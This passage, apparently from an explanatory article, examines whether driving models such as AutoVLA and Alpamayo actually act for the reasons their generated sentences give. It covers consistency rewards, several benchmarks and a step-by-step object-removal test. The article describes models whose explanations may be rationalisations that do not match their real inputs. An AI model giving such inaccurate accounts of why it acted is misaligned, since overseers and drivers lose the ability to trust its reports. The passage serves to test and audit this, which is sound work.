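Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the cars went the way the sentences indicated. When AutoVLA's reasoning specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, no better than chance. The endpoint is a crude measure of a small manoeuvre, since a car that nudges left around a parked van may be back in the middle of its lane by the end, and a bend in the road can determine which side the trajectory ends on.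 Still, AutoVLA's sentences matched its actions far better than Alpamayo-1.5's did, even though their meaning had less influence on those actions, so a match doesn't show that the sentence helped cause the action.

### Training for consistency

Developers have started to reward driving models for acting in line with their stated reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward based on the quality of the reasoning, its consistency with the action, and the quality of the trajectory. A language model compares the reasoning with a reference text and grades whether the reasoning describes the right decision and identifies causes visible in the scene.

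A reward for consistency with the action doesn't test whether the model acted for the stated reason. "Braking because the pedestrian is crossing" is consistent with braking even if the model is braking for a red light. An explanation can also be consistent with the trajectory without influencing it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce both the explanation and the trajectory from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. The reward for reasoning quality doesn't test the model's actual reason either, because a reference text can show what a good reason would be but not what this model relied on.

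Some evidence suggests that a model trained this way makes more use of its reasoning. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in CARLA, a driving simulator. Alpamayo 1.5's developers describe it as fine-tuned specifically to align reasoning with action. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), which proposes monitoring the consistency between the two while the car drives, reports that *VLADriveBench* found Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shaped its actions and ORION's did not. This fits what Manalu and colleagues found on real recordings.

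The training may not be the cause, however. Manalu and colleagues treat the two Alpamayo models as differing only in their final training, but according to *VLADriveBench*, version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data. The simulated images were unfamiliar to both models, which probably made them rely more on the text, so *VLADriveBench* treats its effect sizes as upper bounds.

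Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report a conflicting result in *CausalDriveBench*. When they gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons, its trajectory stayed the same. But they tried this on one scene, whereas Manalu and colleagues used 349 driving events.

Chembu and colleagues also suggest that rewards linking reasoning to trajectories may damage a model's understanding of causes. On 7,285 questions about what influences the car, Alpamayo-1.5 answered 36.9 percent correctly, compared with 70.6 percent for a general-purpose model with the same backbone. Random guessing would score 45.8 percent. A score below chance suggests that poor understanding wasn't the only problem, and the benchmark counted unparseable answers as wrong. Part of the gap may therefore exist because Alpamayo-1.5 learned to write driving decisions and no longer answers "yes" or "no" when asked.

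They conclude that language and planning are decoupled, because accuracy on these questions had a correlation of only −0.1 with trajectory error across 13 models. With so few models, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.5, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction.

### Removing the object named in the sentence

The most direct way to test "braking because the pedestrian is crossing" is to remove the pedestrian and see whether the action and the sentence both change. A reader with access to a model and an image editor could run the test like this:

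1. Choose scenes in which the sentence gives one removable object as the reason. Run each scene with several random seeds.
2. Remove the object from every camera view and every frame, along with its shadow and reflections. Keep everything else, including the car's recorded motion and its route.
3. Let the model write a new sentence and plan a new trajectory, using the same seeds.
4. Record whether the trajectory moves further than it does between seeds, and whether the sentence still gives the object as a reason.
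5. Repeat with an object of similar size that the original sentence didn't mention.

There are four possible outcomes:

| | Sentence drops the object | Sentence still gives the object as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Action changes** | Both depended on the object, so the stated reason passes the test. | The action depended on the object, but the sentence did not. The reason was right, perhaps by luck. |
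| **Action stays the same** | The sentence depended on the object, but the action did not need it. The reason may be a rationalisation. | Neither depended on seeing the object. The model probably relied on other inputs or on habit. |

When changing an object alters both the explanation and the action, the object affected the action, but the explanation may not have. Similarly, *Lost in Fog* (2026) degraded the images given to Alpamayo R1 and found that the trajectory shifted 5.3 times as far on average when the explanation changed as when it stayed identical. A changed explanation could therefore be a useful warning, but severe image damage can alter the explanation and the trajectory independently. Testing whether the explanation influences the action requires keeping the image fixed and editing the explanation, as Manalu and colleagues did.

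If removing a pedestrian from the scene changes the model's explanation but not its action, that does not by itself show that the model is rationalising. A red light may also have been enough to keep the car braking. In that case, the new explanation should mention the light, and removing both the pedestrian and the light should change the action. The recorded motion can also hide the pedestrian's effect, because if the car was already slowing for the pedestrian, the edited scene still includes that deceleration. Using scenes in which the car has not yet started to brake avoids this problem.

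If the sentence still mentions a pedestrian who is gone, the researcher should first check the edit for a leftover shadow.

Manalu and colleagues removed named objects from the images given to AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, using 104 to 164 objects for each model. The new explanations consistently left out the removed object, so these models did use the image when writing their reasons. However, the planned trajectories did not always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck as its reason for nudging right. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would nudge left for a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned trajectory was nearly the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this mismatch occurs.

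Step 5 provides the baseline. Suppose that removing the named object changes the action in 45 of 100 scenes. If removing an unnamed object changes it in 10, the sentences are good at identifying what the model relies on. If removing an unnamed object changes it in 40, the sentences are hardly better than picking an object at random.

A researcher can use the same scenes to test whether persuasive sentences are more likely to be true. Drivers would rate the original sentences without knowing the results of the edits, and the researcher would compare the ratings across the four outcomes. If drivers approve just as often when removing the object leaves the action unchanged, their approval doesn't help identify the sentences that give the real reason.
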